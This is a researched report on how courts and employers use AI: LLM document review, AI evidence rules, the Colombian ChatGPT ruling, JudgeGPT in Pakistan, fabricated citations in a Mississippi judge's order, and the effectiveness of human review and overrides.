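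The expert's opinion is the standard of truth for all these figures. When the expert saw the LLM's reasons for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling presents this as the tool helping a person find missed documents. Cameron replies that the reasons may have been persuasive rather than correct, since no second expert checked the changes and nobody tried to convince the first that documents he had marked relevant were irrelevant. A fairer test would give the expert arguments for and against relevance, including some that are deliberately wrong.

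Even without AI, reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Of the documents that either the expert or the review team marked relevant, both marked only 32 percent. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons between professional reviewers in which this overlap ranged from 16 to 35 percent. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 60 to 81 percent. A contract that promises 90 percent recall therefore means little unless it specifies who decides which documents are relevant.

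### What the other side can find out

The party asking for documents may never see the results of checks on an AI tool's accuracy. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings, then had the AI tool Relativity aiR make the final decision on which of the remaining documents were relevant. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for error rates and an estimate of what the tool had missed. In mid-2026 a federal magistrate judge refused the request because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn was handing over.

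According to Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, it was the first federal ruling to accept an LLM for these final decisions. In 2012 Peck, then a judge, had issued the first ruling to approve technology-assisted review. In the LLM case, the plaintiffs did not object to the LLM itself, so the court did not have to decide how well it worked. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the decision to treat LLMs like earlier review software.

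The rule prevents prolonged arguments about search methods in lawsuits. But it is hard to identify a specific deficiency when you have never seen the missing documents. The search strings make this harder because a document they exclude never reaches the tool, so it can't appear in a sample of the tool's rejects. Parties can avoid some of these problems by agreeing at the start on what the check will cover and who will see the results.

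### Summaries for the judge

Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to turn court filings into a timeline that would take a law clerk up to an hour to prepare. In an age discrimination case, Rodriguez might upload all the evidence and ask the AI to find statements that appear discriminatory.

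That search could return a manager's remark about needing "fresh blood" and miss that the company had stopped sending anyone over 55 on training courses, because that fact doesn't appear in any single sentence. A chronology can leave out a complaint that nobody answered, since there is no reply to put a date on. It can also present one witness's version of a meeting as fact. The law firm Freshfields warns that an LLM may give too much weight to early patterns and fail to revisit them when contradictory evidence appears.

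The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* covers a small 2024 pilot of a tool that summarised interview transcripts. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration law site. But specialists found that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. They removed these summaries before officials saw them, and 23 percent of users still weren't fully confident in the rest. Current models may well do better, but a service that skipped the specialists' check to save time would pass on any remaining errors.

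A judge checking a summary has to look for both false statements and omissions. Tracing each statement back to the record catches false ones, provided the judge reads enough of the source to see the context. Cameron cites Grossman's warning that a citation shows the tool looked at the right document, not that it understood it. To find omissions, the judge has to start from the record and compare it with the summary. Reading a random sample of pages is a weak test in a single case. If a summary omits important facts from 12 pages of a 3,000-page record, a sample of 100 pages has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of those 12.

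The parties know better than the judge where to look for errors in an AI summary of the evidence. The judge can ask each side to list the passages it relies on most and check that the summary covers them, or show both sides the summary and invite corrections. Rerunning the tool with the documents in a different order may also reveal whether the early ones had too much influence.

In a 2025 tax case, the British judge Christopher McNall used AI to summarise documents and said so in his decision. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he checked that the summaries were accurate and did not use AI for legal research, where it can also invent citations.

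### Evidence that software produces

When a swab from a gun contains DNA from several people, probabilistic DNA software can compare how likely the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed with how likely they would be if an unrelated person had. A result of 10,000 means the data are 10,000 times as likely if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 10,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. The result also depends on assumptions, such as how many people left DNA on the gun.

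A defence lawyer can ask a human expert why she assumed that a DNA sample had three contributors rather than four, but can't question a program in the same way, and the technician who ran the program may not know how it works.

Cross-examination can uncover a lot when there is a person to question. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, an engineer testifying for the manufacturer 3M had to explain about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Scarinci Hollenbeck, *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery*, 2026).

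The court has to rely on tests to evaluate software. The most useful test is to run the program on DNA samples from known people and count how often it implicates someone who didn't contribute and how often it misses someone who did. The samples must resemble those in the case, because a program that makes few errors on clean mixtures from two people may make many on a faint mixture from four. An independent expert can also inspect the source code for programming mistakes, though correct code can still apply a bad assumption. Inspecting the code is less informative for a neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from training.

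Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, adds questions for American federal courts about whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether someone can reproduce the result from the system's records, and whether outside evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

A face recognition error can get past several people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video then picked Williams out of a set of photos, which seemed to confirm the match. Detectives discovered the mistake when they showed Williams the still and he held it next to his face. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case. Under a 2024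 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result.

The number of false matches depends as much on the size of the search as on the software's error rate. If a program wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of a million photos will flag about ten innocent people, even if the culprit isn't in the database. The police then need evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as where the suspect was that day.

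### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in American federal courts to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. But a party might avoid that test by offering a program's output without an expert, for example through an employee who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments on the first version of the rule. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared that it would make routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage harder to use, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others objected that poorer litigants couldn't afford the necessary experts. Commenters including the American Civil Liberties Union and the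 New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but didn't recommend adopting it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The accompanying note says courts should usually reject a result that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

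Rule 707 was still a proposal in late 2026. At a meeting in Boston on October 15, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Judges can still test AI evidence under the existing rules, but how strictly they do so may depend on whether an expert presents it. Rule 707 would not have helped Williams, because it would govern what a party may present at trial, and police can act on a match long before trial.

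### Fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication

AI also lets people fake evidence and dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a case of each kind. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California court noticed that a supposed witness in a video spoke in a monotone and that the mouth movements didn't match the words. It dismissed the plaintiffs' case, but said it lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate all their other exhibits. In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court rejected the claim, partly because the people in the videos looked as the accused did when police arrested them. The American committee has drafted a rule for both problems, but has not proposed adopting it. A party that calls an item fake would first have to produce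 enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The committee has held back partly because few such disputes have reached the courts. In one survey, only 15 of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge, though the survey would miss fakes that nobody noticed.

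## Researching and writing court rulings with chatbots

After hearing the evidence, a judge has to find the law that applies, reach a decision and write down the reasons. A chatbot can produce something that looks like all three in a single answer. Readers of the ruling may then struggle to tell which parts the judge worked out and which came from the chatbot.

### The Cartagena ruling

In 2022 a mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's psychological, occupational and speech therapy and to pay for their travel to the sessions. The family was living in extreme poverty. When the insurer didn't grant the fee exemption or answer her about the travel, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure that Colombians can use to protect their constitutional rights. The insurer argued that autism is not in itself a mental disability that qualifies for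 the exemption. In December 2022 a municipal court ordered it to waive the fees and cover the travel for as long as the parents couldn't afford them. The insurer appealed.

On January 30, 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla upheld the order. He reasoned that the insurer hadn't shown that the mother could pay, so the fees were a barrier to health care. According to the Constitutional Court's later review of the case, *Sentencia T-323/24* (2024), Padilla then announced that he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had made. He copied into the ruling four questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers.

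Padilla asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees for therapy, and ChatGPT answered yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. He asked whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases. ChatGPT answered that they probably would if the fee affected the child's right to health, but that each case depends on its facts. In reply to two other questions, it said that the fee is a barrier to health care in some cases and that the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, but it did not name any of those rulings.

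Padilla wrote that he wanted to save time in drafting, after confirming the information, and not to replace the judge's decision. In a radio interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), he said that a clerk could have provided the same text.

The ruling made news around the world, but the record doesn't support reports that ChatGPT decided the case. Padilla's ruling sets out the constitutional rules, discusses a similar earlier case and states its conclusion before it turns to ChatGPT. He later testified that he had made the decision before he used ChatGPT. The municipal court had already reached the same result.

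In his Verfassungsblog article, Juan David Gutiérrez is more critical. The chatbot's answers fill two of the ruling's seven pages and deal with the central legal questions, and he considers them decisive. Some doubt remains, because the order of the paragraphs can't prove the order of Padilla's thoughts. But the ruling would still contain reasons that support its result if those two pages were deleted.

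The answers could still have misled readers. ChatGPT reached the right conclusion but cited the wrong law. Law 1753 exists, but the exemption comes from other health regulations. Gutiérrez found no sign in the ruling that anyone had verified the answers as promised. When he asked ChatGPT for Constitutional Court cases to support the answers, it made up the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that didn't exist.

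### Why Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand

Colombia's constitution gives people the right to have their case decided by a judge whom the law had already made responsible for cases of that kind. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court held that this judge must be human. If an AI makes the decision without a judge's own assessment, the ruling is invalid, however simple the case.

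Padilla's ruling met this requirement because he had assessed the facts, applied the law and reached a decision himself. The court therefore found no breach of due process, but it found that he had misused the tool. He had protected the family's privacy by leaving their details out of his questions. He had only partly met his duty of transparency. He had disclosed the questions and answers, but a judge must also explain how the tool works, its limits, why it was needed and what part its answers play in the decision. He had fallen short on responsibility by including the wrong law and asking a general chatbot how to resolve the case.

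Just over a year after Padilla's ruling, three members of the court's staff put his questions to the same version of ChatGPT to see how far the answers could be trusted. One repeated the questions word for word. The answer about fees was now that the rules vary by country, whereas Padilla had received a plain yes. Another began by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge and was told, in an answer about Colombian law, that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The third claimed to be a law student. The court concluded that the answers change over time and with the context the user gives. A party who reads one answer in a ruling therefore can't tell whether a slightly different question would have produced the opposite answer.

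The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a court ruling, and it answered no. The court treated this answer as a sign that the tool was unsuitable, but it is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own abilities the same way it generates any other text.

The court also set general limits on what judges may do with AI.

| Use | Position under T-323 |
|---|---|
| Assigning cases, scheduling hearings, digitising files, searching case law | Allowed |
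| Tracking precedents, identifying repeated issues, answering common questions from the public | Allowed if the AI doesn't create content, interpret facts or resolve cases |
| Correcting and summarising texts | Allowed if court staff check the result |
| Interpreting facts or evidence, giving the reasons for a decision, making the decision | Forbidden as a replacement for the judge's own reasoning |
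| Entering confidential case data into a privately owned tool | Forbidden |

A judge may ask a general chatbot a descriptive question, such as what autism is or which sources to consult, provided the judge checks the answer. The judge may not ask how to resolve a case, which would rule out Padilla's question about granting a tutela. If a judge doesn't notice that the reasons for a ruling rest on invented material, those reasons may count as false reasons, and the ruling may be invalid.

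The court laid down twelve principles for judges who use AI: transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical self-regulation, good practice, continued monitoring, suitability for the task, and a ban on replacing human reasoning.

The municipal court had ordered transport only to therapy, and Padilla left that order unchanged, so the boy had no help getting to specialists and tests. For the family, this was the most important flaw in the earlier rulings, and it had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The Constitutional Court extended the order to all treatment for his autism. It also told the insurer to inform clinics of the exemption, because some didn't know about it. Padilla had asked ChatGPT only about fees, so its answers couldn't have alerted him to either problem.

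### The guidelines that followed

Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which runs the country's judiciary, to publish guidelines on AI, and the council did so in December 2024. Its *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) reports that about 30 percent of the judges and staff who answered a survey that July had used AI at work, mostly free or commercial chatbots. Almost 92 percent of respondents wanted guidelines.

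The guidelines sort permitted uses by how much care they need. Staff can use AI fairly freely to draft emails, translate documents or prepare presentations. They must review the results in detail when they use it to search for case law, transcribe hearings or draft procedural orders. The strictest duties of transparency, accountability and privacy apply when AI summarises testimony, simulates possible decisions or helps with the reasons for a ruling.

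The guidelines require judges to avoid the free versions of general chatbots. If AI contributes to a decision, judges must record the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts, and mark any text the AI produced. Padilla had already disclosed his questions, the answers and his purpose, and had put ChatGPT's text in quotation marks, but he had used a free version.

In some places the guidelines are looser than the court's ruling. The court allowed AI for support tasks only if it didn't create content, but under the guidelines judges can use it to develop arguments. They can also use it to help decide "standardised and recurring legal problems", but the same guidelines say they should not use AI to solve legal problems. Colombian courts issue thousands of health rulings a year, so a dispute over therapy fees could easily count as a recurring problem. A judge with a case like Padilla's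 could therefore use the guidelines to justify either consulting AI or avoiding it.

### How many American judges use AI

Researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, according to the university's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. The judges were more likely to use tools made for lawyers than general chatbots. The most common task was legal research, for which 30 percent used AI themselves and 39.8 percent said that others in their chambers did.

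The survey's random sample is a strength, but 390 of the judges didn't reply. If none of them had used AI, the share of the whole sample that had used it would be about 14 percent, and if all of them had, it would be about 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it, while those who use it against their court's advice may have been less willing.

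About a third of the judges in the survey allow AI in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Almost half said that their court administration provided no AI training. A clerk who moves from one judge to another may therefore find that a research method that was normal under the first is prohibited by the second, or that the second has no policy on it.

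Some judges disclose their use of chatbots. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and told readers about it, although the court decided the case on other grounds. As in Cartagena, readers could see what the AI contributed and check whether the result depended on it.

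### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Surveys of judges measure how many use AI, not whether it helps them. The largest experiment on whether it helps took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they developed with the country's judicial academy using OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

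When a judge enters a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes for the ten passages that match it best, then adds them to the question before the model writes an answer. The answer cites the passages in footnotes, which the judge can open to read the original text. This should make invented cases less likely and easier to catch, but the model can still misread a real case, and the search can miss the most important one.

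The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups. The table shows how much more the judges with access to JudgeGPT used it than the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use the tool in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
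| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| No JudgeGPT | 182 | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. The training changed both how often they used the tool and what they used it for. They asked it more often to improve or summarise text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions. A judge can check an edited paragraph against the original in a minute, but checking an answer about what the law is may take an hour in a law library.

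Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district with median exposure, about 20 percent of judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training by March 2024, and the estimated gain was 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total. Trained judges didn't report working longer hours. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50, but that figure depends on the estimate of extra cases.

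### Why the gain in Pakistan is uncertain

The researchers randomised individual judges, but Pakistan's official records count cases by district, so they had to compare changes in districts with many trained judges with changes in districts with few. This comparison works if the two kinds of district would otherwise have changed in the same way. The districts looked similar beforehand, which is reassuring, but the records cover only one year after the training began. If a busy district with many trained judges also got a new courthouse or a stricter chief judge that year, the researchers could wrongly attribute the result to JudgeGPT.

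The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3 percent increase, each must have resolved about 32 percent more cases. The average judge reported deciding 115 cases a month, so that would be about eight extra cases a week. But judges with targeted training entered only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. A good template could speed up many similar cases, and trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues. Something else may also have contributed. Records for individual judges would show whether the trained ones accounted for the increase.

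The district estimate also can't separate the effects of the software and the course, because it covers only judges who received both. A course on clear drafting without AI might have produced some of the same gain.

It is even harder to tell whether the extra decisions were correct. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, by less than 1 percent, which is evidence against a large rise in rulings that the losing side thought worth challenging. But cost, time and the chances of success also affect whether people appeal. If 2 percent of losing parties appealed whether or not the judge was right, the appeal rate would stay at 2 percent even if the number of wrong rulings doubled. Well-written but mistaken reasons might even discourage appeals. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues note that there may not be enough to study for several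 years.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the training. The length and readability of the opinions hardly changed. A GPT model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge without being told which came first. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59 percent of pairs from the targeted-training group and 42 percent from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample of the pairs agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

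So the writing probably didn't get worse and may have improved. But the judges submitted these opinions through the course, so the opinions may not be typical of their daily work. LLMs' preference for AI-written text might also have raised the later opinions' scores. And a clear, well-organised opinion may still apply the wrong law. To measure accuracy more directly, experienced judges could decide a random sample of cases from each group, using the case files but not seeing the original rulings. The researchers could then compare how often each group's rulings matched the experienced judges' decisions.

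### Does AI apply the law better than judges?

Judges disagree with one another, so a chatbot that matches a judge's ruling may still be wrong. Experiments avoid part of this problem by using invented cases in which the law clearly supports one answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The researchers varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

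GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

A later experiment tested GPT-5 on a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for federal judges, which is only slightly better than choosing between two laws at random. In an April 2026 lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors.

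One explanation is that judges make mistakes that software can avoid. A defendant's chances shouldn't depend on how likeable the court papers make them seem, and two people with identical claims should get the same answer about which law applies. If so, a judge who disagrees with the model should at least recheck the rule.

The other explanation is that judges use discretion that the law needs. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a rule that usually works may be unjust in an unusual one. A judge may then interpret the rule narrowly or give more weight to an exception, without admitting that sympathy played a part. Posner, who is sceptical about replacing judges, noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

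In the war crimes experiment, the judges' departures from precedent varied with the defendant's character, which fits either deliberate mercy or a bias they didn't notice. The factual errors and inconsistent answers about which law applies in the other experiment are harder to defend as discretion. A further experiment could show judges the rule and the model's answer after they had decided, then ask whether they wanted to change their decision. Judges who had misread the rule would probably change their decision, while those who had departed from it on purpose could explain why.

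Neither result shows that a chatbot can safely research a real case. The researchers gave the models the facts and the relevant law, and there was a correct answer. In Cartagena, ChatGPT had to supply the law itself and got it wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer the best models, so newer ones may do better at research. But even if a model usually gets citations right, a judge can't assume that a particular one is real.

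### False citations in judges' orders

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that banned diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and cited declarations from people who didn't exist or had never taken part in it. The order also misquoted the law and stated that the law had already ended programmes that appear to be fictitious.

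When the state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order, he replaced it without explaining the errors. The original disappeared from the public docket. The new version carried the old date and still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) noted the nonexistent case that month, citing a local news report.

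In October 2025 Wingate told a Senate committee chairman that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight" (MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). Another federal judge admitted a similar failure in an unrelated case.

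By then, Wingate had issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer, and it incorporated the corrected order, including the false citation. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the problem came to light at oral argument. The hearing took place on August 31, 2026, 13 months after reporters first pointed out the nonexistent case. Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one of the judges at the hearing asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision.

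On October 22, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered a different judge to take over the case. Wingate had argued that the errors were clerical and hadn't affected his core reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). But in passages quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeals judges objected that he had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. They also thought he might be tempted to prove that his first view had been right.

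AI was only one reason for the decision. The appeals judges also held that Wingate had misread the law and had barely considered the state's arguments before accepting the plaintiffs' claims, so real citations alone wouldn't have saved the injunction. But the invented material made the other faults harder to excuse, because nobody could be sure how much of the analysis was the judge's own.

Padilla's ruling survived partly because a reader could separate the AI's text from the rest. Wingate removed most of the false material but never showed that the remaining evidence and law supported his order.

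According to Dechert, a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he had drafted cited two cases that don't exist. A rule requiring judges to review their clerks' work would not have caught this, because the judge drafted the order himself.

### How a judge can check the work

These cases suggest a procedure for any order that a judge or clerk prepares with a chatbot.

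1. Before asking about the merits of the case, the judge writes a short dated note with the likely result and the main reasons. Padilla had to rely on his testimony and the order of his paragraphs to show that he had decided first. A note would have been better evidence, and it also gives the judge an independent view to compare with the AI's answer.
2. The judge asks for sources to read or for edits to existing text, not for the result, and leaves out confidential details. The instructions and answers go into the file.
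3. Someone opens every cited case and statute in a legal database, without relying on the chatbot's own summary or link. They check that it exists, that any quotation is accurate, that it is still in force and that it governs the point. *Cousins* would have failed at once. Law 1753 would have passed the first test and failed the last.
4. Someone compares every name, date, quotation and factual claim with the court record. This would have caught Wingate's wrong parties and missing witnesses, which a citation check would miss.
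5. A person who didn't write the draft repeats the checks on the law and the record, and the clerk's office doesn't publish the order until that person and the judge have both signed it. In Oklahoma a second reader could have found the false cases. In Mississippi the signature could have kept an unreviewed draft off the docket.
6. The judge reads the order without the parts that came from AI. If it no longer supports its result, the judge has to supply the missing reasons or reconsider the decision.
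7. If an error gets through, the judge checks the whole order again, along with any later order that relies on it. The original stays on the record, and the correction explains what was wrong and why the result still stands, or changes the result.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 have to cover everything. Sampling makes sense for a million emails, but a single false case can undermine an order. If an order has 30 citations and each has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. If exactly one is false, a random check of ten will miss it two times out of three.

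As with AI summaries of evidence, the judge also has to check the draft for omissions, by comparing it with the authorities each side relied on. If the chatbot finds a case that neither side mentioned, the judge can invite both to comment before relying on it.

Colombia's Constitutional Court warned that using chatbots might add to judges' workload instead of reducing it, because the output has to be checked. If a chatbot saves two hours of drafting but adds 15 citations that take ten minutes each to check, the judge loses half an hour. If it shortens a draft that the judge has already checked, there may be no new citations, and the judge only has to make sure that the meaning hasn't changed.

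## Making human review count

Employers, courts and vendors promise that a person checks the AI's output, and some laws require it. The check improves decisions only if the errors the reviewer corrects matter more than the ones she adds. A judge who doubts a citation can look up the case, but a recruiter reviewing an AI's rejection has nothing comparable to look up, because nobody knows yet how the applicant would have done in the job.

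### What an override rate can't show

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 job applications and gets 900 right. A human reviewer overrides it 100 times, correcting 40 errors but reversing 60 correct results, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 percent. Her employer could truthfully report that she changes one result in ten, which sounds like serious oversight.

She isn't careless. She overrode 40 percent of the wrong results and less than 7 percent of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. But right results are nine times as common. If a is the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects and s the share of its right results that she spoils, her review raises accuracy only when

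c × (1 − a) > s × a

With her figures, her review improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 86 percent of the time. If the AI were right 70 percent of the time, she would raise accuracy to about 77 percent. A reviewer who raises accuracy today may therefore lower it after the vendor improves the model, so the employer has to measure her effect again after each major update.

If her 40 corrections saved good applicants from rejection and her 60 mistakes only caused unnecessary interviews, the review may still be worthwhile. Leaving aside her time, it is worthwhile if a correction does more than 1.5 times as much good as a mistake does harm.

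A low override rate is equally weak evidence. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes research in which managers ignored an AI's performance rating when it wasn't the one they wanted. Suppose an AI correctly gives low ratings to 10 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, and a manager raises six of the men's ratings and one of the women's. The manager has changed only 7 percent of the ratings, but four men and nine women still have low ratings.

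### When managers overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied overrides at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test of skills, personality and responses to job scenarios, and an algorithm scored the answers green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

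Staff turnover was the firms' main problem. Half the workers left within 99 days, although the firms had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. In the 2017 revision of the paper, workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, or about 14 percent longer counting only jobs that had ended. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the earlier version, reports a gain of about 15 percent.

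The researchers then looked at what happened when managers overruled the test. Each time a manager hired someone, they counted one exception for every higher-scoring applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. For example, a manager with three green and two yellow applicants who hires one of each makes two exceptions by passing over two greens for a yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is 33 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent.

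The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6 percent less time in the job, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions out of bias or error, as well as for good reasons.

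Two further checks support this. The first looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same location in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows roughly 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The second check tested whether managers were giving up some tenure to get faster workers. In the six firms with records of output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

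The evidence is limited, though, because nobody assigned managers at random to follow or overrule the test. The researchers could also see only hires, not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would seem to have made exceptions. The result held when they used only groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every opening, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

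The difference between the jobs matters more for a retailer choosing a store manager. These workers did one simple task on their own, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. An interviewer may learn more that a questionnaire would miss about a future store manager than about these workers, and tenure is a poor measure of how well someone runs a store.

The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that making none is best. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which a firm sometimes does best by capping exceptions. A cap makes managers save their exceptions for the cases they feel surest about, which helps if they are more often right when they feel surer.

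### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by overriding the AI too rarely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this automation bias by having 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. In each round, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race.

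The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral AI. With biased AI, they followed its preferences up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

The bias was hard to catch partly because no single recommendation was clearly wrong. When four candidates are equally good, any three of them make a defensible shortlist. The bias becomes visible only across many shortlists, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may never have a reason to object. The employer has to look for it in the totals or test for it with paired résumés.

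This was a laboratory experiment, but professionals did not do much better in a European one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. An employer would see the other 45 percent as vigorous oversight, but the professionals were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests before fairness, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

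Practice may not teach people to disregard poor recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, describes their experiment in which people didn't learn to do this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

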